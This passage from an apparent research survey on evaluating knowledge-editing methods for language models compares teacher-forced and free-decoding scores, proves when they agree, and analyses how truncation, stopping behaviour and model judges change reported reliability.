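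The problem persists in a larger model. Ren and colleagues report single-edit reliability on zsRE of 57% for ROME, 33% for MEMIT and 38% for AlphaEdit with Llama-2-13B. ROME and MEMIT score well below their results on the smaller but newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so model family seems to matter at least as much as size. Ren and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, and He and colleagues up to 8 billion, all far smaller than the strongest current models.

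Both benchmarks also include events, each of which involves several facts. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to break each event into triples for the weight-changing editors, then asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions about the event. The unedited model answered 7% correctly, compared with 17% after editing with ROME, 15% with AlphaEdit and 44% with SCR. Even with SCR, the model got more than half wrong, so part of the difficulty lies in working out what an event implies.

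None of the three papers in this group isolates the effect of teacher forcing. They compare their free-decoding scores with near-perfect teacher-forced scores from earlier papers, which also used different models, settings and scoring rules. Their results are good evidence of how often edited models answer correctly, but they can't show how much of the difference from the earlier scores comes from the decoding. Measuring that requires scoring the same edited models both ways, as Yang and colleagues did. Some newer work on editors also reports both scores, including *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), which evaluates lifelong editing.

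## When the two scores must agree and when they differ

Teacher forcing and free decoding both start from the prompt, so the model has the same input when it predicts the first token of an answer. The inputs can differ only after the model has predicted a wrong token, which limits how much of the gap between the two kinds of score can come from the decoding itself.

### Agreement up to the first wrong token

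Write y\*₁ … y\*_L for the gold answer, tᵢ for the teacher-forced prediction at position i and gᵢ for the token that greedy decoding writes there. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* gives both formulas, which differ only in the earlier tokens:

tᵢ = argmax_v p(v | x, y\*₁ … y\*ᵢ₋₁)

gᵢ = argmax_v p(v | x, g₁ … gᵢ₋₁)

With the same prompt and tokenization, greedy decoding produces output that begins with the gold answer if and only if every teacher-forced prediction is correct.

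To prove this, suppose first that every teacher-forced prediction is right. At position 1 both inputs are the prompt, so g₁ = t₁ = y\*₁. If greedy decoding has reproduced the first i − 1 gold tokens, its input at position i is the prompt followed by those tokens. This is also the teacher-forced input, so gᵢ = tᵢ = y\*ᵢ. By induction, greedy decoding reproduces all L gold tokens. Conversely, suppose greedy decoding reproduces the gold answer. Then its input at every position is the same as the teacher-forced input, so each teacher-forced prediction matches the greedy one and is right.

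By the same reasoning, both procedures make their first mistake at the same position, with the same wrong token, and can differ only after it. In the earlier example about "If I Were a Boy", both begin with "Beyoncé".

In practice, the two scores can differ because the tests are run differently. The inputs differ if a tester includes an instruction in only one test. They also differ if the answer begins with a space in only one test, because many models use different tokens for a word with and without a leading space. Rounding can also change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, depending on whether the model processes the whole answer in parallel or one token at a time.

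The result also depends on greedy decoding. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that always taking the most probable next token may not produce the most probable sequence. Suppose "Hans" has a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "Hor" 0.4, but no continuation of "Hans" has a probability above 0.4, while "Hor" is continued to "Horacio Coppola" with a probability of 0.95. The correct name then has a probability of 0.38, against at most 0.20 for any name that starts with "Hans". Beam search could find the correct name even though the teacher-forced prediction at position 1 is wrong.

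A stricter teacher-forced score gives 1 if all L predictions are right and 0 otherwise. By the proof, this all-tokens score equals exact match on a greedy answer cut at the gold length. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its strict score in two ways that are equivalent up to the gold length. In one place, every gold token must rank first at its position, and in another, the model must generate exactly the gold string.

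The gold tokens in the input therefore can't make a wrong answer fully correct. They can only add matches to an answer that already contains an error, so at the gold length all of the inflation comes from partial credit. If the gold answer is a single token, partial credit is impossible and the two procedures always agree.

### From a match ratio to a share of correct answers

Papers usually report the mean match ratio, a, and leave out the share of answers that are right in every token, s. But a puts limits on s. A fully correct answer contributes 1 to the mean, and an answer with an error contributes at least 0 and at most (L − 1)/L. So

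s ≤ a ≤ s + (1 − s)(L − 1)/L,

and solving the right-hand inequality for s gives

1 − L(1 − a) ≤ s ≤ a.

If a = 0.96 and L = 5, a hundred answers contain 500 tokens, of which 20 are wrong. If each wrong token falls in a different answer, 20 answers have an error and the share of correct answers is s = 0.80. If the wrong tokens fill four answers completely, s = 0.96. s must lie between these two values. When answers differ in length, the upper limit still holds, and the lower limit holds if L is the length of the longest answer.

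These limits are tight enough to be useful for short answers. An editor with a match ratio of 96% on answers of up to five tokens gets at least 80% of them right at the gold length, as long as the prompt stays the same. In Yang and colleagues' work, average WILD reliability is between 39% and 56%, depending on the dataset, so partial credit could not explain the whole drop for answers this short. At the same match ratio, the lower limit falls to 20% for 20-token answers and to zero for 25-token answers.

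A common way to get a single estimate is to assume that errors at different positions are independent and equally likely, which gives s = a^L, or 0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82 for the example above. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the formula for a model that samples its tokens. If each token has about an ε chance of being wrong, given the correct tokens before it, the whole answer is right with probability (1 − ε)^L. With ε = 0.01 and 200 tokens, the chance of at least one error is more than 86%.

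For sampling from a single prompt, a^L follows from the product rule of probability. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so a^L must instead describe results across a set of questions. It is then correct only if success at later positions is independent of success at earlier ones, which there are good reasons to doubt.

Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which almost all the difficulty is in one token. The model sees a description of a graph with several arms leading out from a central node, and it must write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. The difficult token is the one that chooses the arm. After that, each node has only one possible successor, which the model can look up in the prompt. Models trained in the usual way chose the arm no better than chance. But when the researchers supplied the correct first step and let a model generate the rest, it completed even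 paths of length 40 with little loss of accuracy.

Suppose there are five arms and the path has five nodes, including the centre. Under teacher forcing, the model always gets the centre and the last three nodes right, and it guesses the node after the centre correctly a fifth of the time. The match ratio is then (4 + 0.2)/5 = 0.84, but only 20% of the complete paths are right. This equals the lower limit, 1 − 5 × 0.16 = 0.20, whereas the independence formula gives 42%.

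Names often work in a similar way. Liu and colleagues point out that once "Massachusetts" is in the input, a model may assign high probability to "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

Errors can also bunch together in a few answers, which moves s towards its upper limit. An edit that fails completely may cost every token of one answer and leave the other answers untouched. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that clustered errors of this kind are one reason why long outputs are more reliable than (1 − ε)^L suggests. They also argue that only a small share of tokens, about 5% to 10% in the studies they cite, carries most of the risk. Their replacement formula gives these key tokens a separate error rate:

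(1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k of the n tokens are key tokens. The formula is a synthesis of other people's results, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark. It also concerns much longer texts than the answers in editing datasets. With one key token and no other errors, though, it gives the same result as the graph task: s equals the lower limit.

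So a^L can be too high or too low. It is also mostly unnecessary, because a tester who has the token-by-token results can count the answers with no errors.

### What happens after the first error

Researchers worried about the effect of early mistakes long before model editing existed. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the concern to work on imitation learning and structured prediction from 2006 and 2010. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described the mismatch between teacher-forced training and free decoding in neural text generation. A mistake in free decoding can put the network in a state unlike any it was trained on, which leads to more mistakes.

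Later that year, Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text and never to its own predictions. Both groups proposed changes to training. A teacher-forced test leaves out the situation that worried them, in which the model continues from its own mistakes, because the tester puts the correct token back into the input after each one.

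*Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017) distinguishes cascading errors, which lead to a series of bad decisions, from local errors, which have milder effects. In its example, the reference sentence is "The cat purrs" and the model writes "dog" as the second word. "Purrs" would then be a poor continuation, so the original target no longer makes sense. Likewise, if an edited model begins a name with "Hans" instead of "Hor", the rest of the target name no longer fits.

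However, a low free-decoding score does not prove that errors accumulated. Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that the usual argument about accumulating errors assumes the model predicts each next token well when the earlier ones are correct. This assumption fails in the graph task because the model gets the first decision wrong. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two problems by explaining how a model that has not learned the crucial early token makes a mistake there that leads to others.

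The position of an edited model's first error would help to separate these cases. If the first error is usually at the first token, the edit has probably failed to change the model's initial choice. If it tends to come later, the model starts the new answer but doesn't reliably continue it. Yang and colleagues report averages over whole answers, so their results can't show which is more common.

### The same edits scored both ways

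In their controlled study on Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues changed the decoding while keeping the match ratio and cutting every output at the gold length. They did this once with the bare question and once with WILD's short instruction. The reliability scores, in per cent, were:

| Editor | Bare question, teacher forcing | Bare question, free decoding | With instruction, teacher forcing | With instruction, free decoding |
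|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 80.0 |
| ROME | 98.5 | 96.7 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.5 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| WISE | 90.8 | 76.5 | 83.8 | 59.2 |
| GRACE | 99.8 | 99.6 | 41.2 | 3.6 |

With the bare question, free decoding lowers the scores of four of the editors by less than four points. FT-M's score doesn't change, as the proof requires, because a match ratio of 100% means there are no errors for the gold tokens to correct. WISE drops by 14 points. With the instruction, the drops are larger for every editor, ranging from 8 points for ROME to 38 for GRACE.

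Yang and colleagues observe that the weaker methods generally lose more and explain this by error propagation. Part of the explanation may be simpler. By the proof, teacher forcing can raise an answer's score only if the answer contains an error, and weak editors produce more such answers. The instruction also makes errors more common, which fits the larger losses in the last two columns.

Exact-match scores from the same study make it possible to estimate how much the gold tokens help. With the instruction, 78.3% of ROME's free answers match the gold answer exactly at the gold length. By the proof, an all-tokens teacher-forced score would be about the same, whereas the teacher-forced match ratio is 93.0%. The other 21.7% of answers account for the rest of each average, so these wrong answers must have matched on about 68% of their tokens with teacher forcing and about 31% with free decoding.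 GRACE's exact-match score is only 0.3%, so its 41.2% under teacher forcing is almost entirely partial credit.

These estimates are approximate because the exact-match check probably did more than compare tokens. With the bare question and free decoding, GRACE has a match ratio of 99.6% but an exact-match score of 90.0%. If every rejected answer contained a wrong token, those answers would average only one error in 25 tokens, which is implausible for short factual answers. Formatting differences may explain some of the rejections.

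Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most serious flaw in the older protocol. Supplying the gold tokens is only part of the problem, at least for the better editors. Adding the instruction and then switching to free decoding lowers ROME's score from 98.5% to 85.1%, and using all the WILD settings in this study lowers it to 55.6%. Most of the further drop comes from text generated beyond the length of the gold answer, which teacher forcing also excludes from the score.

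### Why free answers sometimes score higher

Because s cannot exceed a, exact match at the gold length cannot exceed the teacher-forced match ratio for the same prompt. If a free-decoding score is higher than the teacher-forced score, the tester must have changed something else. For example, ROME's score on CounterFact paraphrases with Llama-3-8b rose from 42% to 49%, but the second test also used WILD's prompt, stopping rule and judge.

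The judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the gold answer. If the gold answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model answers "MIT", a teacher-forced test counts the first prediction as wrong. The model may still match some of the later tokens, but the answer scores 0 under the all-tokens rule.

Liu and colleagues found that differences in wording are very common. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 zsRE locality questions and had a judge compare its answers with the gold answers. The judge accepted about a third. Even on the questions with accepted answers, the model matched the complete gold answer token by token only 0.5% of the time.

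A correct answer can also come a few tokens late. Suppose the gold answer is the single token "baseball" and the model would write "He plays baseball". The teacher-forced prediction at position 1 is "He", so the score is 0, and the test ends before the model reaches the right word. The judge in WILD evaluates the whole answer, and its instructions include a full sentence as an example of a correct reply. With a longer gold answer, the teacher-forced score usually falls less, because the tester supplies the missed first token and the model can match the rest.

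The evaluation in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* shows the same reversal, with higher scores under free decoding than under teacher forcing. It counts a free answer as correct if the gold text appears anywhere in an output of up to 16 tokens. On paraphrases from MQuAKE-Remastered, a collection of questions for testing edits, AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 49.7% with teacher forcing and 51.4% with free decoding. For GLIME, the paper's own editor, the scores on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are 71.6% and 81.2%. Free decoding also used a question format and chat template suited to the model, so the prompt may account for part of the increase.

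The match ratio is a poor fit for free answers because it compares the output with the gold answer position by position. One missing or extra word can make every later word count as wrong, even if the answer is acceptable. Ranzato and colleagues give an example of the same problem in training. If the target is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk", so training would push the model to write it twice. Teacher forcing restores the alignment after each step, so some of the losses in the table above may come from shifted answers that a reader would accept.

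### Whether a test may use the gold answer

In effect, Yang and colleagues object to teacher forcing in tests because a test of whether a model answers correctly may give the model only what a user could supply. Teacher forcing also gives it the earlier tokens of the gold answer, so a teacher-forced score is not a rate of correct answers.

The rule about what a user could supply should cover only the model's input and the point at which its output ends, since every test uses the gold answer somewhere. A judge reads the gold answer, and exact match compares the output with it, but this is harmless because it happens after the model has finished. Teacher forcing breaks the rule on both counts, because the gold answer supplies the earlier tokens and sets the output's length.

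The rule also applies only to tests that claim to measure answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the correct first step into the input to find out whether errors would accumulate in later steps when the model did not have to make the hard first choice. Their result does not measure the model's success rate on the task. Researchers can similarly use teacher forcing to study what an edit has changed inside a model.

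Teacher forcing supplies the gold tokens as input for every answer longer than one token. Whether this distorts the result depends on the score. It distorts the match ratio, which also counts predictions that follow tokens the model would not have produced. It does not distort the all-tokens score in the same way, because when all the predictions are right, the input tokens are the ones the model would have written anyway. The all-tokens score is therefore the share of questions for which the model's greedy output begins with the gold answer.

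Teacher forcing takes little compute, and its defenders could argue that it was meant to check whether the model has stored an association, never to measure answers. But the match ratio is a weak measure of stored facts too. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the unedited model had a match ratio of 40.6% on questions where the judge accepted its own answer and 37.6% on those where the judge did not. This three-point difference is very small for a score meant to detect knowledge. The top prediction at the first position is better evidence, because the model makes it from the question alone.

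The all-tokens score needs the same single pass through the network, and the tester only has to replace an average with a check that every position matches. In the same test, it was zero on the questions where the judge rejected the model's answer. On questions from a version of CounterFact, it was again zero where the judge rejected the answer and 35.7% where the judge accepted it. The score therefore misses many facts that the model has, but it gives no credit for completing a name that the model would never have started.

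This fully answers the objection about the supplied tokens, but not the one about length. To address length, a tester could add an end-of-text marker to the gold answer and require the model to predict that too. By the same proof, a success would then mean that the model writes the gold answer and stops. However, a model that ends its answers with a full stop or a line break would fail this test, even if a user would be happy with the answer.

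## Answers that do not stop

A teacher-forced test supplies the length of the gold answer as well as its tokens. If the answer has L tokens, the score depends on L predictions. Whether the model stops after a complete answer depends on prediction L + 1, which the test never checks. A model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and stops therefore gets the same score as one that writes the name and continues for a page.

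Free decoding doesn't remove this advantage if the tester cuts the output at the gold length. *HoReN* (2026), a paper about an editor for long runs of edits, uses greedy decoding but generates exactly as many tokens as the target has and reports the share that match. A reader could easily assume that the edited model had stopped on its own. Tests that search for the gold answer in the first 16 or 30 tokens avoid using the gold length, but they ignore the rest of the output.

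### The truncation experiment

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of length in their controlled study on Llama-3-8b. The edited models decoded greedily, and the output either ended at the gold length or ran until a natural stop, such as a full stop or a line break. A model judge scored the output in both cases. The reliability scores, in per cent, were:

| Editor | Bare question, gold length | Bare question, natural stopping | With instruction, gold length | With instruction, natural stopping |
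|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 20.2 | 75.1 | 52.8 |
| ROME | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.3 | 55.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.6 | 46.1 | 70.4 | 52.9 |
| GRACE | 99.2 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 70.0 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 10.8 |

Greedy decoding produces the same tokens whichever stopping rule applies, so nearly all of the difference must come from text beyond the gold length. With the bare question, FT-M's answers are all correct up to the gold length, but the judge rejects four out of five because of the text that follows.

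The instruction makes the models much better at stopping. With the bare question, ROME's score under natural stopping is 50% of its score at the gold length, and with the instruction it is 71%. The same ratio rises from 20% to 70% for FT-M and from 52% to 75% for MEMIT, but only from 7% to 22% for WISE. A likely reason for the improvement is that the labels "Q:" and "A:" make the prompt look like part of a quiz, where a line break usually follows a short answer.

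The stopping rule may cause a few failures. If the tester ends the output at the first full stop, "J. R. R. Tolkien" becomes "J", and the judge will probably reject it. Such failures would make natural stopping look slightly more harmful than it is, though they can hardly explain losses as large as FT-M's.

### What the models add

Yang and colleagues examined the text beyond the length of the gold answer and found repetition, irrelevant information and false information. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, without any punctuation that would have ended the output.

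Another question asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament. The gold answer was Mary Kom, and the model wrote that Mary Kom is the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. The edit probably made the model begin with the right name, and the model then continued with something it already associated with her.

The third question was "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", with the gold answer "April 1st". The model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which contradicts the answer it had just given.

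When cut to the length of the gold answer, all three outputs are identical to it, but they would affect a user differently. The Nobel Prize output gives the right name in an odd form, while the April Fools' Day output would probably leave the user with the wrong date. The Mary Kom sentence contains the right name but nothing about her being nominated. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of continuation occurred, so it is unclear how many of the rejected answers were merely repetitive.

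### Which change costs the most

The controlled study makes it possible to follow ROME's score from the older protocol to WILD, one change at a time. In per cent:

| Decoding, length and metric | Bare question | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, gold length, match ratio | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| Free decoding, gold length, match ratio | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Free decoding, gold length, model judge | 95.4 | 78.3 |
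| Free decoding, natural stopping, model judge | 47.8 | 55.6 |

With the bare question, ROME loses about 51 points, and 48 of them disappear when the output runs to a natural stop. Removing the gold tokens from the input costs less than two points. With the instruction, free decoding costs 8 points, the judge 7 and natural stopping 23. (The paper gives the judge's score at the gold length as 78.3% in one place and 78.9% in another, which makes no practical difference.)

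The other editors can be compared by starting from the older protocol, adding the instruction and then making the remaining changes in the same order. These are the points that each editor loses at each step:

| Editor | Instruction | Free decoding | Model judge | Natural stopping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 6.3 | 13.7 | 4.9 | 22.3 | 47.2 |
| ROME | 5.5 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 22.7 | 42.9 |
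| MEMIT | 5.8 | 12.1 | 8.2 | 17.5 | 43.6 |
| GRACE | 58.6 | 37.6 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 99.8 |
| WISE | 7.0 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 37.4 | 80.0 |

Natural stopping causes the largest loss for every editor except GRACE, accounting for 40% to 53% of each editor's total loss. Free decoding causes the second-largest loss for these four editors, and that loss is especially large for WISE.

When the prompt includes the instruction, free decoding already removes most of GRACE's score, which was mostly partial credit, so letting the output run to a natural stop can lower it little further. With the bare question, GRACE's edits do take effect, and its score falls from 99.2% to 30.1% only when the model has to stop by itself. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's poor results to wrong text after a correct answer, and this explanation does fit the results for the bare question.

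The size of each loss depends on the order of the steps. Adding the instruction lowers ROME's score by 5.5 points under teacher forcing, but raises it by 7.8 points if the output already runs to a natural stop. For FT-M, the same instruction lowers the score by 6.3 points under teacher forcing and raises it by 32.6 points with a natural stop. The instruction makes the edited model less likely to begin with the right answer but more likely to stop after giving it, and a test that ends at the gold length measures only the first effect.

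Natural stopping can't come before free decoding, so this problem can't be solved by averaging each effect over all possible orders. It is therefore safer to say that natural stopping lowers ROME's score by 23 points with the instruction and 48 without it than to give a single figure for its share of the drop.

Yang and colleagues rank teacher forcing as the worst flaw, but they count the leaked answer length as part of it. Under that definition, the ranking holds for ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and WISE. If teacher forcing means only supplying the gold tokens, then cutting the output to the gold answer's length is the worse flaw for all four. Switching to free decoding but keeping the cut, as *HoReN* does, may therefore leave most of the score inflation in place.

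### Whether the edits include a stop

An edited model may keep generating text after the new answer because the edit's target didn't mark where the answer ends. If the target is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the optimisation makes those tokens more probable but doesn't train the model to stop after them.

To find the value v\*, ROME's code tokenizes the new object without adding special tokens, appends all but the last of the object's tokens to the prompt, and computes the prediction loss only on them. The model never processes the complete answer during this search, so nothing in the loss constrains what it predicts after the answer.

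In *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, a later paper with the same lead author, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) write that earlier editing implementations commonly leave out the end-of-sequence token. As a result, they say, the edited model typically produces irrelevant or incorrect text after the right answer. Because standard fine-tuning includes the token, they added it to the targets for every editor they tested.

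This is a plausible explanation, but their main experiments all use the token and so can't show how much it helps. A rough comparison with the earlier study is possible for FT-M on Mistral-7b. Both papers made many edits to this model one after another, finishing each before starting the next, and scored the results under WILD:

| Dataset | Earlier study, older targets | Later study, with end token |
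|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 46.5% | 41.1% |
| CounterFact | 53.8% | 59.7% |

The end token made no consistent difference here. It may still have helped, because later edits can overwrite earlier ones, which could hide an improvement in stopping. On Llama 3, FT-M's zsRE score rose from 1.3% in the earlier study to 75.3% in the later one, but the later study also switched to the instruction-tuned version of the model.

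Yang, Tang and colleagues also trained FT-M the way fine-tuning is usually done, with several passes over the whole set of edits. FT-M then scored between 99.7% and 100% on zsRE with all three models they tested. Edited models can therefore give a correct answer and stop almost every time under WILD, so changing the weights does not have to make answers run on. It is unknown how much of the success came from the end token.

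### The missing control

Yang and colleagues also do not report how often the unedited model fails to stop. Llama-3-8b, going by its name, is the base model, which was trained to continue text but not further trained as an assistant, so it may not stop after one short answer to a bare question. Some of the losses attributed to editing could therefore come from the original model's tendency to keep generating text.

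A simple control would be to take questions that the unedited model answers correctly at the gold length, let the model continue to a natural stop, and count how many answers the judge still accepts. If the judge also rejected about half of these longer answers when the prompt was the bare question, most of ROME's 48-point drop would have little to do with the edits.

The differences between editors suggest that the original model's habits aren't the whole explanation. With the bare question, both FT-M and ROME get at least 95% of the answers right at the gold length. Both edit the same model and are tested with the same stopping rule, but under natural stopping ROME keeps half of its score and FT-M only a fifth. The edits must therefore affect what the model generates after the answer, at least for FT-M.

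SCR, the retrieval baseline in the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, also provides some indirect evidence. It scored high even though the judge received up to 50 tokens of the unedited model's output, so trailing text can't have led it to reject many of those answers. But that model was instruction-tuned and the judge's instructions were different, so the result can't replace a control on Llama-3-8b.

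### A comparison with diffusion models

Masked diffusion language models handle length differently from models that write from left to right. The researcher chooses a fixed number of blank positions in advance, and the model fills them in over several steps, often beginning with its most confident predictions. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and optimised each edit with exactly as many blanks as the new object had tokens.

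They then varied both the output length and the number of steps among 8, 16 and 32. The success rate on the edit prompts stayed between 82% and 86% for LLaDA and between 93% and 95% for Dream, so allowing longer outputs did little harm. This is only weak evidence about stopping, because about 98% of the CounterFact targets are a single token for LLaDA, and the test measures whether the prompt elicits the new object, which doesn't require the rest of the output to be clean.

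Park and Jo attribute failures with longer targets to a gap in the optimisation. It used only a completely blank output, but during generation the model has to continue from partly filled ones. When they included these intermediate states in the optimisation, much of the lost performance returned. ROME has a similar gap at the end of the answer, because its optimisation leaves out the state in which the model has written the whole name and must choose what comes next. Adding an end token to the target would bring that state into the optimisation.

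### Whether a repeated answer is a failed edit

Under WILD, a model that writes the correct name ten times fails, because Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to reject repeated answers. The judge's prompt includes an example in which "Malia and Sasha", written four times, is an incorrect answer to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The low scores under natural stopping therefore depend partly on what Yang and colleagues chose to count as correct.

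One argument for treating repetition as a formatting fault is that the model gives the new fact instead of the old one, so the edit has worked, and a reader would understand the answer. A developer could also remove the repetition without knowing the gold answer, by cutting the output where the name starts again. On this view, it makes little sense to give "Röntgen Röntgen Röntgen" the same score as the name of a different physicist.

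On the other hand, WILD is meant to test whether an edited model is fit for use, and few people would want to deploy one that can't end a sentence. Repetition can also be a sign of wider damage. In *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), models edited many times with MEMIT could no longer write coherent sentences and repeated words instead. For one of the prompts, "Danielle Darrieux was born in", the unedited GPT-2 XL wrote a fluent sentence about Montreal.

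Those models had received a long sequence of edits, whereas the truncation experiment used single edits. After single ROME edits to Llama-3-8b, locality on QAEdit was 92% under WILD, so the model still answered most unrelated questions as before. Any repetition after a ROME edit is probably limited to prompts about the edited fact. FT-M's locality was 61%, which makes broader damage more likely.

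Both views are reasonable. A repeated correct answer should count as a success if the aim is to test whether the edit changed the fact, but as a failure if the aim is to test whether the model can be used as it is. The April Fools' Day answer fails on either view.

The choice could change the results considerably, but it would not remove the gap. With the instruction and natural stopping, the five editors in the controlled study average 34%. If the judge ignored everything after the gold length, they would average 54%. If it forgave only repetition, the average would fall between the two, since some of the rejected continuations were irrelevant or false. The same editors average 97% under the older protocol, so even 54% is a drop of more than 40 points. ROME scores 56% with natural stopping and would score 78% if the judge ignored the extra text.

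Yang and colleagues don't report free-decoding scores at the gold length for Llama-2-7b-chat, the model behind the 38.5% average. That average is best understood as the share of answers that were both correct and cleanly finished. The share that gave the right fact in any form was probably higher, but measuring the difference would require counting the repeated correct answers separately.

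## Exact match, model judges and what a correct answer shows

When an edited model answers freely, the tester has to decide whether its answer is correct. Most editing studies use one of four grading methods, and the choice can change both the scores and how the editing methods rank. Even a correct answer is limited evidence about the edit, because a model can write the new answer to one question and still rank the old one higher in another test.

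### Four ways to grade a free answer

Exact match is the strictest method, so "Lithium" fails if the reference answer is "lithium". In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) avoid this kind of error by ignoring case, punctuation and spacing, and they require only that the output begin with the reference answer. Even this looser rule rejects aliases and indirect answers.

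Searching for the gold string leads to the opposite error, because it accepts any output that contains the string. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that begins "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with the gold answer "Rome". The model wrote that De Gasperi worked in the Italian Parliament and later added that he was born in Rome, so the search counted the birthplace as a correct answer. In another case, the model named HBO as the channel on which *Running Mates* premiered and mentioned the gold answer, CBS, several sentences later.

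A search can also be right by accident. One question asked whether Julius Hoffman was still alive, and the gold answer was "no". The model described how Hoffman was found dead, which answers the question, but the only "no" in its output was the first two letters of "not".

A model judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict can handle all of these cases in principle. Its errors come from its instructions and its training. Many editing datasets install false facts, and a judge that relies on its training may mark a successful edit as wrong. Pohl and colleagues therefore instructed their judges to treat the new answer as true. The instructions also settle borderline cases, such as whether a repeated answer is acceptable.

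Graded judges score answers on a scale instead of marking them correct or incorrect. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, had a judge rate answers from 0 to 5 for factuality and fluency, and converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The average is easy to misread as a success rate. After ROME edits, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 65.8 for factuality, but only 56.7% of its answers received full marks and 24.2% received zero. Partial credit accounts for the other nine points, and it affects the match ratio in the same way.

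Yang and colleagues also considered BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing a language model's internal vectors for them. They rejected it because it gives too much credit to wrong answers that are close in meaning to the right one. If the right answer to a factual question is a physicist's name, for example, a different physicist's name should score zero.

### Three metrics on the same answers

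In their controlled study on Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues scored the same free answers with the match ratio, a judge and exact match. They cut every output at the gold length. The reliability scores, in per cent, were:

| Editor | Bare question: match ratio | Judge | Exact match | With instruction: match ratio | Judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
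| ROME | 96.7 | 95.4 | 90.3 | 85.1 | 78.9 | 78.3 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 88.6 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| GRACE | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| WISE | 76.5 | 70.0 | 64.6 | 59.2 | 48.2 | 46.0 |

With the instruction, the judge and exact-match scores are within about three points of each other, and both are below the match ratio for every editor.

With the bare question, GRACE's exact-match score is almost 10 points below its match ratio. The answers are short, so wrong tokens alone can't explain a gap that large. The judge's score suggests that string formatting is partly responsible, because the judge must have accepted most of the answers that exact match rejected.

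The judge and exact match probably agree closely because the output is cut at the length of the gold answer, which leaves no room for a sentence around the answer. Under natural stopping, a model that answers "Her husband was Horacio Coppola" would fail exact match but satisfy most judges. Yang and colleagues offer exact match as a cheaper metric for WILD, but they do not compare it with the judge under natural stopping.

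### How well judges agree with people

Yang and colleagues do not report any check of their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against human ratings. Other editing studies have checked theirs. Pohl and colleagues rated 200 outputs by hand and compared their ratings with two judges and a string search, using the first 24 tokens of answers from GPT-J. Agreement varied by dataset:

| Method | Agreement with human ratings |
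|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as judge | 90–96% |
| String search | 88–92% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct as judge | 63–76% |

The larger judge was slightly better than the search and the smaller one was much worse, so replacing the search with a judge does not always help. The sample was also harder than usual, because Pohl and colleagues took 150 of the 200 examples from cases where at least one editor's output contained the gold answer only in the second half of its 64 tokens. Agreement on ordinary outputs may well be higher.

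*SAKE* (2025), a paper on editing models that process audio, used GPT-5 mini as its judge. In samples of 210, the judge's verdicts matched human verdicts 98.6% of the time on correctness and 97.6% of the time on whether an answer had stayed the same after the edit. Ren and colleagues used a larger Qwen model as the judge and found 96% agreement.

These rates limit how much a judge can distort a score. If a judge and a person disagree on 5% of a set of answers, their success rates can differ by at most five points. A judge of this quality could not produce the drops of 40 points or more that Yang and colleagues found, but it could easily reverse the order of two editors three points apart. There is still no direct evidence that GPT-4o-mini is this accurate with the instructions Yang and colleagues gave it.

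### A ranking that depends on the method

Pohl and colleagues also tested whether the scoring method favours particular editors. They compared MEMIT with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, and with two methods that put facts in the prompt. One of these supplies all the facts in the current batch, and the other retrieves the four that best match the question. They sampled 2,048 examples from each of four datasets and applied the edits in batches of 16. The string search covered the first 20 tokens of the output. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the scores in per cent were:

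| Method | Comparison of two probabilities | Teacher-forced match ratio | String search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 86.6 | 31.2 | 46.2 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 35.6 | 44.2 |
| All facts in the prompt | 79.4 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
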